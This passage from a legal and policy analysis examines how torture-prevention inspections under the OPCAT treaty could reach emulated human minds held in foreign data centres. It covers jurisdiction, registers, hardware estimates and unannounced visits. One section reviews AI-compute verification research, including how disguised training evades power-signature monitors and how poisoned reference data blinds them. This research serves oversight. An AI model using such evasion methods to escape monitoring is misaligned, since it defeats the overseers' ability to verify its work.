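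Even where the sending State's inspectors could enter, they could not fix every problem. Norway's mechanism, the Parliamentary Ombudsman, visited Norgerhaven. Its *Visit report Norgerhaven Prison, 19–22 September 2016* (2017) praises the relations between staff and inmates and notes that inmates felt they had more freedom of movement than in Norwegian high-security prisons. But Norway had given up its power to investigate and prosecute ill-treatment there. Inmates' medical records were in Dutch, and they had no workable way to complain about health care. The Ombudsman warned of a "legal vacuum" when two States divide responsibility unclearly. The Committee against Torture went further, recommending that Norway refrain from renting detention facilities abroad, according to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *Detention facilities abroad*.

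State A would struggle to borrow the Dutch argument by pointing to the foreign operator and the foreign law governing the contracts. The Netherlands relied on treaties under which another State kept responsibility for the prisoners, while the company in the invented case has only a commercial lease. A lease between two firms does not take a building out of a country's jurisdiction. State A would have a better excuse if it had signed a treaty with State B that made the rented hall inviolable, like the premises of an embassy. The idea is not far-fetched, since the Tilburg agreement contained provisions on inviolability and immunities.

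### Detention sent offshore

Australia has forcibly transferred asylum seekers to Nauru and Papua New Guinea, and has resisted advice that its human rights obligations extend to them there, citing those countries' sovereignty or "jurisdiction". The Kaldor Centre's *Draft general comment No. 1 on places of deprivation of liberty* (2023), a submission from refugee lawyers at a Sydney university, attributes some of the confusion to the two meanings of "jurisdiction". In general international law, the word refers to the limits within which a State may lawfully use its power, whereas in human rights law, jurisdiction depends mainly on whether the State actually has enough power over a place or a person to be responsible for what happens there.

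The Subcommittee's draft used the phrase "legal competence" to define jurisdiction. The lawyers asked the Subcommittee to remove the phrase because they feared States would read it as limiting their obligations to territory where they have lawful authority. The final comment omits the phrase and cites other UN bodies that rely on effective control, even outside a State's borders.

The Subcommittee also added a rule against evasion, similar to one the Kaldor Centre had asked for. A State party cannot in good faith avoid visits by deliberately outsourcing detention to another country or to an international zone. If a place of detention is outside the State's effective control, the State must still do everything in its power to get inspectors in, for example by making agreements with other governments.

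This rule would apply to a government that kept emulations of its convicts on servers abroad. It would not clearly apply to a private company, even one that moved its instances to a country outside the treaty to avoid inspection, because no State would have outsourced anything. The rule would come closer to applying if the company's home government had encouraged the move.

### What States A, B and C would owe

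Suppose first that all three States have joined the Optional Protocol. State A, where the machines are, has the clearest duty. If its authorities know or should know about the 30 instances and leave them where they are, it must admit both the Subcommittee and its own national mechanism. The host's ignorance would not excuse State A, since the duty belongs to the State. State A also should not be able to use a confidentiality clause in the lease to refuse entry. In practice, it would need a law that lets inspectors into private data centres and obliges hosts and operators to cooperate.

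It is more doubtful that State B would have to admit the inspectors. It registered the company, so it can pass laws for it, fine it or perhaps strike it off the register, and a lawyer might argue that this amounts to control. The Committee against Torture extends States' duties to cases where they control persons in detention "directly or indirectly", and State B may be able to order the company to release everyone. But article 4 concerns places, and the place is in another country. Cases of control abroad also usually involve the State's own soldiers, officials or contractors. If registration were enough, a State would be responsible for every private nursing home that its companies own abroad.

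The Kaldor Centre's distinction has a different effect here. Leaving out "legal competence" helps asylum seekers whom a government controls in fact but not in law. State B's hold over the company is mostly legal, so emphasizing factual control weakens the instances' claim on State B. State B most likely has no duty to allow a visit unless its own authorities are responsible for the confinement, in which case the advice for sending States applies almost directly. Even without a duty, State B could require companies to accept inspections as a condition of registration.

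State C has the staff, who may matter most because they can pause, edit and restore the instances from their office. State A has only technicians who replace broken parts. The office in State C is hard to call a place of detention because it holds nobody, though inspectors would still want to question the staff. The treaty lets inspectors interview anyone who may have relevant information, but it does not say that State C must produce witnesses for a visit to State A.

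The rented Dutch prisons had a milder version of this problem. According to the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, one sending State's mechanism was concerned that it was practically prevented from monitoring. Its inspectors needed to interview and advise the staff, whom the Netherlands had apparently recruited. The Subcommittee advised the mechanisms of both countries to liaise and consider joint visits. That would suit States A and C well, but the advice was written for agreements between governments, and these States have no agreement.

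If State A has not joined the Protocol, States B and C could ask it to let inspectors in, put pressure on the company, or forbid their own citizens to work for the company. None of this would give the Subcommittee a right to enter the building.

### One person in two countries

An operator could in principle run one instance on machines in State A and State D at the same time. The better view is that both States would have to admit inspectors, as they would to a prison built across their border. Each government might object that it has only half a computation on its territory, which is not a person, but an engineer at either site could stop or tamper with her. Shared jurisdiction, as at Tilburg, fits this case well. It should not extend to every country whose cables carry her data, or the treaty would reach any State with an internet exchange.

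Signal delay makes such a split less likely, at least for fast instances. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. For an instance running at 100 times normal speed, the computer has to simulate a millisecond of brain activity in a hundredth of a millisecond, and in that time the signal travels two kilometres. If the two halves of the brain had to exchange signals every simulated millisecond, the sites could be no more than about two kilometres apart. If an exchange every ten simulated milliseconds was enough, the limit would be about 20 kilometres. These figures are rough, and nobody knows what an emulation would require, but they suggest that an operator could split a slow instance between distant countries, and one running at 100 times normal speed only near a border.

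Moving a whole instance is a more realistic way to change countries. The operator pauses her in State A, sends her data over a network and restarts her in State D, perhaps within minutes. State A's duty continues after she leaves, because the Subcommittee reads article 4 to cover places where people were previously held. State D's duty begins when she arrives, however briefly she stays. If the operator keeps the old copy as a snapshot, there may be something to inspect in both States.

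Acquiescence is harder to show for a short stay. Suppose the operator moves its instances every ten minutes to wherever electricity is cheapest. Ten minutes is nearly 17 hours to an instance, but too little time for a government to learn of her arrival. Inspectors would have to argue that the State tolerated the operator's whole practice of running people on its territory, even if it didn't know of any particular arrival. The Subcommittee's examples of ships, aircraft and international transit zones support this argument, because States know that people pass through them without knowing every passenger.

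Transfers can also hide abuse that neither end would allow. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found that Norway routinely put prisoners in body restraints on flights to and from the Netherlands without assessing each person's risk. A paused instance would feel nothing on the way, but somebody could copy or alter her before she woke.

### Computing outside the treaty

All of this helps only in countries that have joined the Optional Protocol. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 96 parties in July 2026, about half the States in the world. The United States and China, commonly ranked first and second for data-centre capacity, were not among them. The United States leads on all the usual measures, including buildings, electricity and advanced chips. Both countries have promised to prevent torture under the 1984 Convention, but they have not agreed to the Protocol's preventive visits.

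India, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not parties either. Germany, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Australia and Brazil have all joined, so the treaty does cover some large hosts. But most of the world's computing power is probably outside the treaty's reach, even though half the world's States are parties.

Ireland, where several large American technology companies have data centres, signed the Protocol in 2007 but has still not ratified it, as its Ombudsman for Children's Office, OCO (2026), told a UN review of the country's human rights record. The Irish Penal Reform Trust announced in *Belgium ratifies the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture (OPCAT)* (2024) that Belgium had ratified, but the Dutch database records only a signature. The UN's total of 96, from November 2025, matches the database's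 list without Belgium, which suggests that Belgium had not completed ratification.

The duty to admit inspectors depends mainly on where the machines are, not who owns them. If an American company ran emulated persons in Frankfurt, Germany would have to admit inspectors once the other conditions of article 4 were met. A German company doing the same in Virginia could turn those inspectors away, although American law might give others a right to enter. Belgium needed a treaty with the Netherlands to keep prisoners at Tilburg, and the arrangement cost it almost 40 million euros in 2011. An operator might need only a new hosting contract to move emulated persons abroad, so it could choose a country outside the treaty far more easily than a prison service can.

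Operators could also look for places the Protocol does not reach inside States that have joined. The Government of the Netherlands said in 2016 that the Protocol applied only to the European part of the Kingdom, which left out its Caribbean islands. New Zealand excluded Tokelau when it ratified. The Australian National Preventive Mechanism noted in 2023 that not all of Australia's federal, state and territory governments had named a visiting body, although article 29 extends the Protocol to every part of a federal State.

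Article 24 also lets a new party postpone either the Subcommittee's visits or the creation of a national mechanism for up to three years. The Philippines postponed the Subcommittee's visits when it joined in 2012, and in 2017 Australia postponed its duties on a national mechanism for three years. Over three years, an instance running continuously at a speed ratio of 100 would live through 300 years.

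## Finding and counting emulated persons in a data centre

Articles 14(1)(a) and 20(a) of the Optional Protocol require States to tell the Subcommittee and national inspectors how many detainees there are and where. Without these figures, inspectors could hardly use their right to choose which places to visit. Article 12, in the Centre for International Law's copy, also requires the State to provide all other relevant information the Subcommittee requests.

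A prison service knows how many inmates it has, but State A does not know how many people are held on private servers, so inspectors would learn little from access to all the government's information. A law that requires operators to cooperate with inspectors would therefore also have to make the operators count the people they hold and report the number. The treaty does not say this explicitly, but it is hard to see how State A could keep its promise otherwise.

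### Five, thirty or fifty people

The company in the invented case could report three totals and defend each one. It could report five people, because it scanned five donors and counts each donor's copies as one person. It could report 30, the number of instances running. Or it could report 50 by including the snapshots, which may or may not be persons under the treaty.

Counting only the five donors is the least useful option for inspectors. Two instances copied from the same donor share a past but then live separately, and one can be in pain while the other is well. To prevent ill-treatment, inspectors need to count everyone who can suffer independently of the others, just as prisons count identical twins as two inmates. That gives at least 30. The form could list the 20 snapshots on a separate line, so that nobody has to settle their legal status before filling it in.

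The count also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the company uses ten of its 30 running places for copies that it deletes after six minutes' work on one task. Each of those places holds 240 copies a day, or 2,400 across all ten. An inspector who counted at noon would find 30 people, but 2,420 would have lived there over 24 hours. Prison services have a milder version of this problem and can report both the number of inmates on a given day and the number of admissions over a year. Operators should report both kinds of figure too.

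Even then, the head count doesn't measure how much time the instances experience. At a speed ratio of 100, the 30 instances together experience 3,000 days for each calendar day, as much as 3,000 prisoners would. If the company doubled the ratio, the head count would stay at 30, but the instances would experience twice as much time between visits, and twice as much could go wrong.

Some emulated persons would be hard to list under a single donor. Bradley and Saad's Emma, for example, is a blend of thousands of donors. At first her processing is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to have beliefs or desires. She then passes through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis, and becomes coherent only after the equivalent of several million years of brain activity. A register that listed her only after she could hold a conversation would omit a very long period in which she may already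 have been suffering. It would be safer to start the entry when the operator first runs her.

### What a register would record

No State keeps a register of emulated persons, so the one below is a proposal, based on what the treaty entitles inspectors to know.

| Entry | What the operator would record | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | The person or people whose brain scans it used | Finding out which instances share a past |
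| Instance | A permanent number, the state it was copied from and the machines it runs on | Counting people and locating them |
| Snapshot | When and why the operator stored it, and every place that holds a copy | Finding people who are paused |
| Speed ratio | The current ratio and every earlier one | Converting clock time into lived time |
| Running time | Every start, pause and restart | Working out how long each instance has lived |
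| Deletions | What the operator deleted, when, why and on whose order | Following up people who have left the count |

Inspectors could check such a register by confirming that the number of instances running today equals the number running yesterday, plus those the operator has since started or restarted, minus those it has paused or deleted. If the operator removed someone without recording it, the totals would not match. Deletion entries therefore have to stay in the register permanently. The check would not detect a person whom the operator never entered.

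The register would contain intimate information, and articles 16 and 21 forbid publishing personal data without the express consent of the person concerned. Inspectors could still publish totals. To publish more, they would need consent from the instance and perhaps from the donor too, since much of the data would describe both.

### How much hardware thirty people would need

An inspector who distrusts the register could compare it with the machines. For that she would need to know how much computing one person takes, and nobody knows. The usual starting point is a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It gives separate estimates for different levels of biological detail. If it is enough to model which cells fire and when, without the chemistry inside them, the roadmap puts the demand at 10^18 operations a second for one person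 in real time. (Its own inputs are 10^15 connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19. A factor of ten is small beside the other uncertainties.)

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, the figure used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). One person emulated in real time would then need 1,000 chips, and thirty people running at 100 times real time would need 3 million. At roughly 700 watts each, those 3 million chips alone would draw about 2.1 gigawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 10 megawatts for a facility with 10,000 such chips, which would put the total nearer 3 gigawatts.

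No existing data centre could supply this. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that all the large sites Epoch AI had catalogued together held 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That is about 3 million chips, as many as the company would need, so it would have to use every chip at those sites.

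The invented case, in which the company rents part of a commercial data centre, therefore assumes great progress. If better chips and leaner models together made emulation a thousand times more efficient, the 30 instances would need about 3,000 chips and 2.1 megawatts. Many businesses rent that much. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres draw more than about 1 megawatt.

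The result depends heavily on the assumed level of detail, as the next table shows. The second row uses the central estimate of a brain's computing power from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). The paper calls this estimate a "deliberately rough yardstick" rather than the amount that would reproduce a mind.

| Assumption | Operations a second, one person in real time | Chips for 30 people at a speed ratio of 100 | Power for the chips |
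|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap, firing of cells, after a thousandfold gain | 10^15 or equivalent | 3,000 | 2.1 megawatts |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 30,000 | 21 megawatts |
| 2008 roadmap, firing of cells | 10^18 | 3 million | 2.1 gigawatts |
| 2008 roadmap, electrical activity within cells | 10^22 | 30 billion | 21 terawatts |

The last figure is roughly humanity's total rate of energy use. Sandberg himself distrusts such sums. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), he remarks that assuming a number of operations and working out the energy cost "will give you any answer you want". An inspector could not calculate how many people a rack holds by looking at it, but she could ask an operator how much computing each declared instance uses and check whether the total matches the machines.

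Memory may matter more than speed. The roadmap estimates that storing one person at the level of firing cells would take 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has about 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding her entirely in it would take 100,000 chips, a hundred times as many as the arithmetic requires in real time. Running her more slowly would not reduce that number. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a successor to the roadmap, find that memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a human-scale model that ran on 14,012 graphics processors, although it had only about a twentieth of the connections that the roadmap assumes. The thousandfold gain would have to cover memory as well as arithmetic.

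### Looking for people nobody has declared

An operator hiding emulated persons would leave them out of the register, so inspectors would need other signs. The closest research is on how an outsider could check what a data centre is computing, in order to verify a possible future agreement between governments to limit the training of dangerous AI systems. Nobody has tested these methods on emulated persons, so all the uses suggested here are inferences.

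Shavit's 2023 design is an early example and has influenced much of the later work. At random moments, each chip would copy the AI model in its memory to the owner's storage and keep a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The owner would also keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the records. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

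Inspectors could also use random sampling to look for hidden people. If hidden people occupy a fraction *q* of a host's chips, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of theirs with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If one hidden person runs on 1,000 of a host's 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 230 chips for a 90% chance of including one of hers. If emulation became a thousand times more efficient, she would fit on a single chip, and inspectors would need to sample 90,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that an inspector could tell, by examining a chip, whether it was running part of a person.

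Shavit's logging would also be hard to justify for emulated persons. It would require the operator to store copies of chips' memory, and every copy would hold a fragment of the mind of someone the inspections were meant to protect.

**Chip purchases.** A few firms make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes sales fairly easy to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An operator could collect 3,000 chips without standing out, but could hardly collect 3 million in secret. In the invented case, purchase records would also lead only to the host, which owns the machines and has an ordinary reason for buying them.

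**Billing.** The host measures how much computing its customer uses so that it can charge for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud providers already collect most of the data needed for monitoring, because they use it for billing and fraud detection. It describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The proposal is meant for AI training. For emulated persons, the bills would be most useful when compared with the register. If the register listed 30 instances and the bills showed 10% more chip-hours than those should use, three more people might be running, though the company might also have been testing software.

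**Power and heat.** Large data centres have cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A facility of about 1 megawatt can have the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. Satellite images would probably not identify an operator that put its 2 megawatts in an unmarked warehouse. If the operator rented space in a data centre whose location was already known, the images would not show what it was doing there.

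**Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator could later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The paper does not cover hidden hardware. An instance in a closed simulated world might exchange almost no data with the outside, but moving her would be much more visible. An instance of 8,000 terabytes would take more than a week to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second, and sending her in ten minutes would require about 100 terabits a second. Unless the operator could compress her greatly, the rapid moves between countries that would frustrate inspectors would be obvious in the host's traffic records.

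**Whistleblowers.** An engineer who had worked on the scans could tell inspectors about things the meters don't measure. Articles 15 and 21 forbid officials to order or tolerate any sanction against people for giving information, "whether true or false", to the Subcommittee or a national mechanism. But the company's staff are in State C, which is not bound by these articles if it has not joined the treaty. A small operation also employs few people who might talk. In Emma's story, employees with ethical concerns tend to leave OpenMind quietly for other jobs.

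Because each of these methods can fail, proposals for AI treaties combine them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues (2025), which describes six layers of verification. Its measures include inspectors, cameras and sensors inside a facility, and satellites and whistleblower protection outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities are the weak point, because inspectors can keep watching chips they know about, but unknown chips are harder to find in smaller facilities. Emulated persons would pose the same problem if they ever became cheap to run.

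*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires operators to switch chips off if inspectors cannot be sure that nobody is using them for forbidden work. This standard remedy would be dangerous in a data centre that might hold emulated persons. Interrupting AI training by mistake wastes time and money, but switching off chips that were running people would at best pause everyone on them, and it could destroy whatever the operator had not saved.

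### Telling one kind of work from another

In 2023, Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training an AI model or doing something unrelated, such as modelling the climate. Gargiulo and Kulp have since made progress in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their software used only the current to distinguish training, ordinary use of a trained model and non-AI work, and was 97% accurate even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model.

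They also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. After they had prepared the software with other tricks, it still detected at least 99% of the disguised recordings for three of the four methods. The fourth method trained only a small addition to the model between stretches of ordinary use, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

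These are good results for AI treaties, but none of the three categories is for emulated persons. The software would have to put an emulation in one of them, presumably ordinary use or non-AI work. To add a fourth category, researchers would need recordings of emulations, and no human emulation exists. Today's brain simulations are the nearest substitute, but a real emulation might run quite differently.

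Another approach avoids this difficulty because it needs no examples of what inspectors are looking for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip doing only the work its operator had declared and flagged whatever looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and did not let the operator adapt its methods of hiding training to the detector.

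If a tenant had declared weather forecasting, such a monitor might well react to an emulation even if nobody knew in advance what an emulation looks like. The alarm would mean only that the tenant was doing something other than forecasting. The monitor would also need honest reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely, and it raised no alarm on the declared work. If an operator was already running emulated people when inspectors made their first recordings, those people could become part of the normal pattern.

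Kimpson's method is even weaker against an operator that declares some emulated persons and hides others. If the company registered 30 instances and ran 35, the extra five would look just like the rest, and only the total amount of computing could give inspectors a clue. Testing the equipment also raises an ethical problem. Kimpson suggests that verifiers run some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, which exposes some faulty monitors, but the equivalent test for emulations would involve starting an emulated person.

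### Why size and shape do not reveal a mind

Even if the technical problems were solved and an inspector knew exactly how much computing a tenant used and in what pattern, that might not show whether the tenant was running an emulated person. A tenant drawing 2 megawatts could be training a language model, answering customers' questions or designing aircraft. Even if the pattern clearly indicated a simulated brain, that brain might not be modelled on any particular person's. In the simulations reviewed in the 2008 roadmap, researchers had usually set the properties of individual cells at random rather than taking them from a scan. According to the roadmap, a random model and an emulation with the same structure need the same amount of storage. A neuroscience institute running a random model could therefore use as much electricity as the company in State A.

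Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. A power meter cannot tell the two apart, so an inspector would have to question them or examine how they work. Encryption could prevent that examination.

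A small footprint proves equally little. Any rule that exempted tenants below a certain size would rest on a guess about how efficient emulation can become, and it would give operators a reason to run people slowly. A tenant's size also doesn't show how those people live, because simulating their surroundings would take far less computing than running them. The roadmap estimates that a convincing simulated environment for all the senses would take on the order of several hundred trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can supply at its peak. On the roadmap's estimate, the person herself would need about 1,000 H100s. Replacing an instance's flat by the sea with a bare cell would therefore barely change the company's electricity bill.

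## Entering without notice

Meters, bills and purchase records can at most suggest that a tenant is running emulated persons. To find out how those persons live, inspectors have to go inside. In the Centre for International Law's copy of the Optional Protocol, articles 14 and 20 give inspectors access to all places of detention and the liberty to choose which of them to visit. The power to arrive without warning follows from these two rights, although the Protocol never uses the word "unannounced", because announcing a visit in advance would give the operator time to change what the inspectors see.

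### What a government knows beforehand

The Subcommittee cannot visit a country without notice, because Article 13 requires it to notify States of its programme so that they can make practical arrangements, such as issuing credentials. Under its *Guidelines of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2015), the Subcommittee publishes the programme at the end of the session in which it adopts it, and publishes the dates of each visit one week after giving them to the State.

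The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture does not have to say where in a country it will go. On 12 May 2026 the UN announced that a delegation would be in France from 17 to 23 May, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body To Make First Visit To Places Of Detention* (2026). The announcement listed the kinds of place the delegation could visit but did not name any prison or hospital. The delegation may also change its programme during the trip. A prison governor can therefore know that inspectors are in the country but not whether they will visit his prison.

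National preventive mechanisms are always in the country, so they can visit without any warning. Under the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Guidelines on national preventive mechanisms* (2010), States should guarantee that they can make unannounced visits "at all times to all places", including places where they only suspect that someone is detained. The Austrian mechanism, which made 423 visits in 2025, usually comes unannounced, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Austrian NPM publishes Annual Report 2025*.

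This difference matters more for servers than for prisons, because a prison has to stay where it is, while an operator could move or pause everyone it holds within a week of the Subcommittee publishing its dates. The national mechanisms would therefore have to make most of the surprise visits to data centres.

### Grounds for turning inspectors away

Article 14(2) allows a State to object to a visit by the Subcommittee only on grounds of national defence, public safety, natural disaster or serious disorder in the place itself. The ground must be "urgent and compelling" and must temporarily prevent the visit. A declared state of emergency is not enough on its own. Article 20, which covers the national mechanisms, lists no grounds for objection, so on the text a State has even less room to refuse its own inspectors.

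The host in State A would probably raise trade secrets, customers' privacy and the absence of the operator's lawyer, but none of these is on the list. It might have a stronger case on national defence if the army rented the next hall. But a year-round tenancy would not *temporarily* prevent a visit, and the State could screen off the army's machines instead of closing the building. A fire or a flood would be a good reason to wait, but it would also endanger the instances, so inspectors would want to know who was looking after them.

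States have other ways to cause delay. Article 36 requires members of the Subcommittee to respect local laws, though without prejudice to the treaty's purposes. Members could reasonably be barred from carrying drinks into a server hall, but requiring them to register two days ahead would defeat a surprise visit. Under article 13(3), a State may also oppose a particular outside expert, and the Subcommittee must then propose another. Few people would be able to inspect an emulation, so losing one of them could leave a delegation of lawyers and doctors unable to understand the machines. The Subcommittee would have to settle which experts are going well before the trip.

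### Four obstructed visits

Governments have kept the Subcommittee out of places it chose to visit. Under its guidelines, a delegation that meets an obstacle first calls the State's contact person and then a minister. If neither solves the problem, the delegation can suspend the visit or consider ending it, but it has no power to force entry.

The first well-known case was in Azerbaijan. In September 2014 the delegation suspended its visit after the authorities stopped it from visiting several places of detention, as UN News' *Citing ‘official obstruction,’ UN body dealing with torture suspends Azerbaijan visit* (2014) reported. The delegation had been assured of unrestricted access. It returned from 16 to 24 April 2015 and had "unhindered access", according to UN News' *During Azerbaijan visit, UN experts welcome 'unhindered access' to places of detention*.

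In Ukraine, a visit that began on 19 May 2016 ended early because the delegation could not enter some Security Service sites. Ukraine's deputy justice minister, whose account the Human Rights House Foundation published, said the Subcommittee would continue only if the service guaranteed "immediate access without notice" to any place where people might be held. The delegation returned from 5 to 9 September and saw the sites, according to the University of Bristol's *UN torture prevention body concludes Ukraine visit* (2016). ZMINA's *Visit of UN SPT to Ukraine’s Security Service premises* reports that Tetiana Pechonchyk, who headed a Ukrainian human rights centre, welcomed this but thought it unclear what the experts had managed to see. A promise of access without notice is less useful after more than three months of negotiation about the same buildings.

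The Subcommittee suspended its visit to Rwanda in October 2017 because the government had barred it from some sites and made confidential interviews impossible, according to Reuters' *UN torture watchdog ends trip to Rwanda citing obstruction* (2017). The Government of Rwanda's *Statement on SPT Mission Termination* called the suspension an act of bad faith. It listed the prisons, police stations, military headquarters and psychiatric hospital that the delegation had seen, and said that staff had immediately resolved any technical issues. In February 2018 the Subcommittee decided to resume the visit, but terminated it in June. It had not terminated a visit before, in 11 years and more than 60 visits, according to The EastAfrican's *UN anti-torture team cancels Rwanda visit, again*. The UN's programme for 2026 includes a new visit to Rwanda.

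Australia was the second country where the Subcommittee ended a visit for good. The visit was due to run from 16 to 27 October 2022, but the Subcommittee suspended it on 23 October. The states of New South Wales and Queensland had refused it entry to some facilities, according to BBC's *Australia UN visit*. The Subcommittee terminated the visit in February 2023 because Australia could not give the necessary assurances within a reasonable time, as the country's own monitors explained in the Australian NPM Network's *NPM Network Joint Statement 21 February 2023* (2023).

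In all four cases the inspectors got into some places. The treaty seems to work least well for the sites that a security service or state government most wants to keep closed. Several authorities might want to keep inspectors out of a data centre, since a ministry of defence, a privacy regulator and a ministry eager for foreign investment could each ask for an exception.

### Whether surprise finds more

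The best experiment on surprise inspections did not find that inspectors learn more when nobody expects them. Denmark used to tell its public hospitals the dates of their accreditation surveys 8 to 10 months ahead. Critics complained that this created an "arranged reality", according to Veeva's *Unannounced periodic surveys on public hospitals*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, therefore randomly assigned 12 hospitals to surprise surveys and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups complied with the performance indicators.

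Reviews of inspections in health and social care add little. Flodgren and colleagues' Cochrane review *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (2016) found only two eligible studies, and neither compared surprise visits with announced ones. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks and colleagues, 2013) addressed that comparison for nursing homes but found very little published research.

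The Danish result is a reason for caution about claiming that surprise is always worth the trouble, but it may not carry over to detention. The surveyors were checking whether hospitals met accreditation standards, and hospitals do not normally hide their patients. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could also have missed a modest difference. Some failings, such as a shortage of nurses or a badly designed ward, are hard to correct even in ten months.

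For a server, the value of surprise probably depends on what inspectors are looking for. If the company's terms of service give instances no right to move, an announced visit will reveal that too. An operator can much more easily change how it treats a particular instance on a given morning. With notice, it could roughly restore the instance to last week's condition before the inspectors arrive, which a hospital cannot do with its patients.

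### An hour at the door

At a speed ratio of 100, an hour's delay at reception lasts about four days for an instance. If someone is mistreating her, she endures it for those four days. The suspension of the Ukrainian visit, from late May to 5 September, would have lasted about 28 years for her.

The engineers in State C still think and type at human speed, so the ratio does not help them directly. But they could use the hour to put an instance through four days of coaching. An operator could also have its emulated workers spend those four days preparing for the visit.

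An instance who runs continuously experiences a century between yearly visits, so inspectors are very unlikely to arrive while abuse is under way. If visits come at random, on average once a year, the chance that at least one falls within a period of abuse lasting *L* years of clock time is 1 − e^(−*L*). Abuse that lasts a year in a human prison therefore has a 63% chance of coinciding with a visit. For the instance, a year of abuse takes 3.65 days of clock time, or a hundredth of a year, and the chance falls to 1%.

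To give instances the equivalent of a yearly prison visit, inspectors would have to come about 100 times a year. Visiting four data centres that often would take nearly all the visits the Austrian mechanism now makes. No inspectorate could sustain this, so the State would have to cap the speed ratio or require equipment that keeps records between visits. Unannounced visits would still be useful, because the operator would not know when inspectors would compare the records with the machines.

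### How quickly other inspectors get in

Other inspectorates have powers over company computers or over sites that a government would rather keep private. Those powers are possible models for a law in State A, though each inspectorate has a different purpose.

**Competition law.** The European Commission searches companies it suspects of price-fixing or other anti-competitive conduct. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets its officials enter business premises, examine and copy records in any medium, seal rooms and records, and ask staff for explanations. The Commission must inform the national competition authority beforehand but does not have to warn the company. Its explanatory note for companies allows them only a short delay to consult a lawyer. Officials can search servers and cloud storage, have email accounts blocked and ask for administrator access. A company that obstructs them risks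 a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. If it refuses entry, the national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

Inspectors using these powers have met with tampering. In 2012 the Commission fined the Czech company EPH and a subsidiary 2.5 million euros over an inspection in 2009. Officials had ordered the company to block certain email accounts, but somebody changed the password to one of them, and an employee had messages diverted from others. Inspectors who order a system to be left alone therefore also have to check that the people with administrator rights are obeying.

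The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that States are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, versions of which many States have accepted, it must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a visit. If its inspectors are already at a site for other work, it can ask to see any place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals and examine certain records. A State can ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets and other sensitive information without preventing the inspectors from doing their work.

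Managed access would suit a data centre with many tenants. Inspectors could see the company's racks while the host covered other customers' screens and labels. The notice periods would work far less well, because deleted data may leave no trace. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a day's warning partly because radioactive material is hard to clean up completely and sampling can detect tiny traces.

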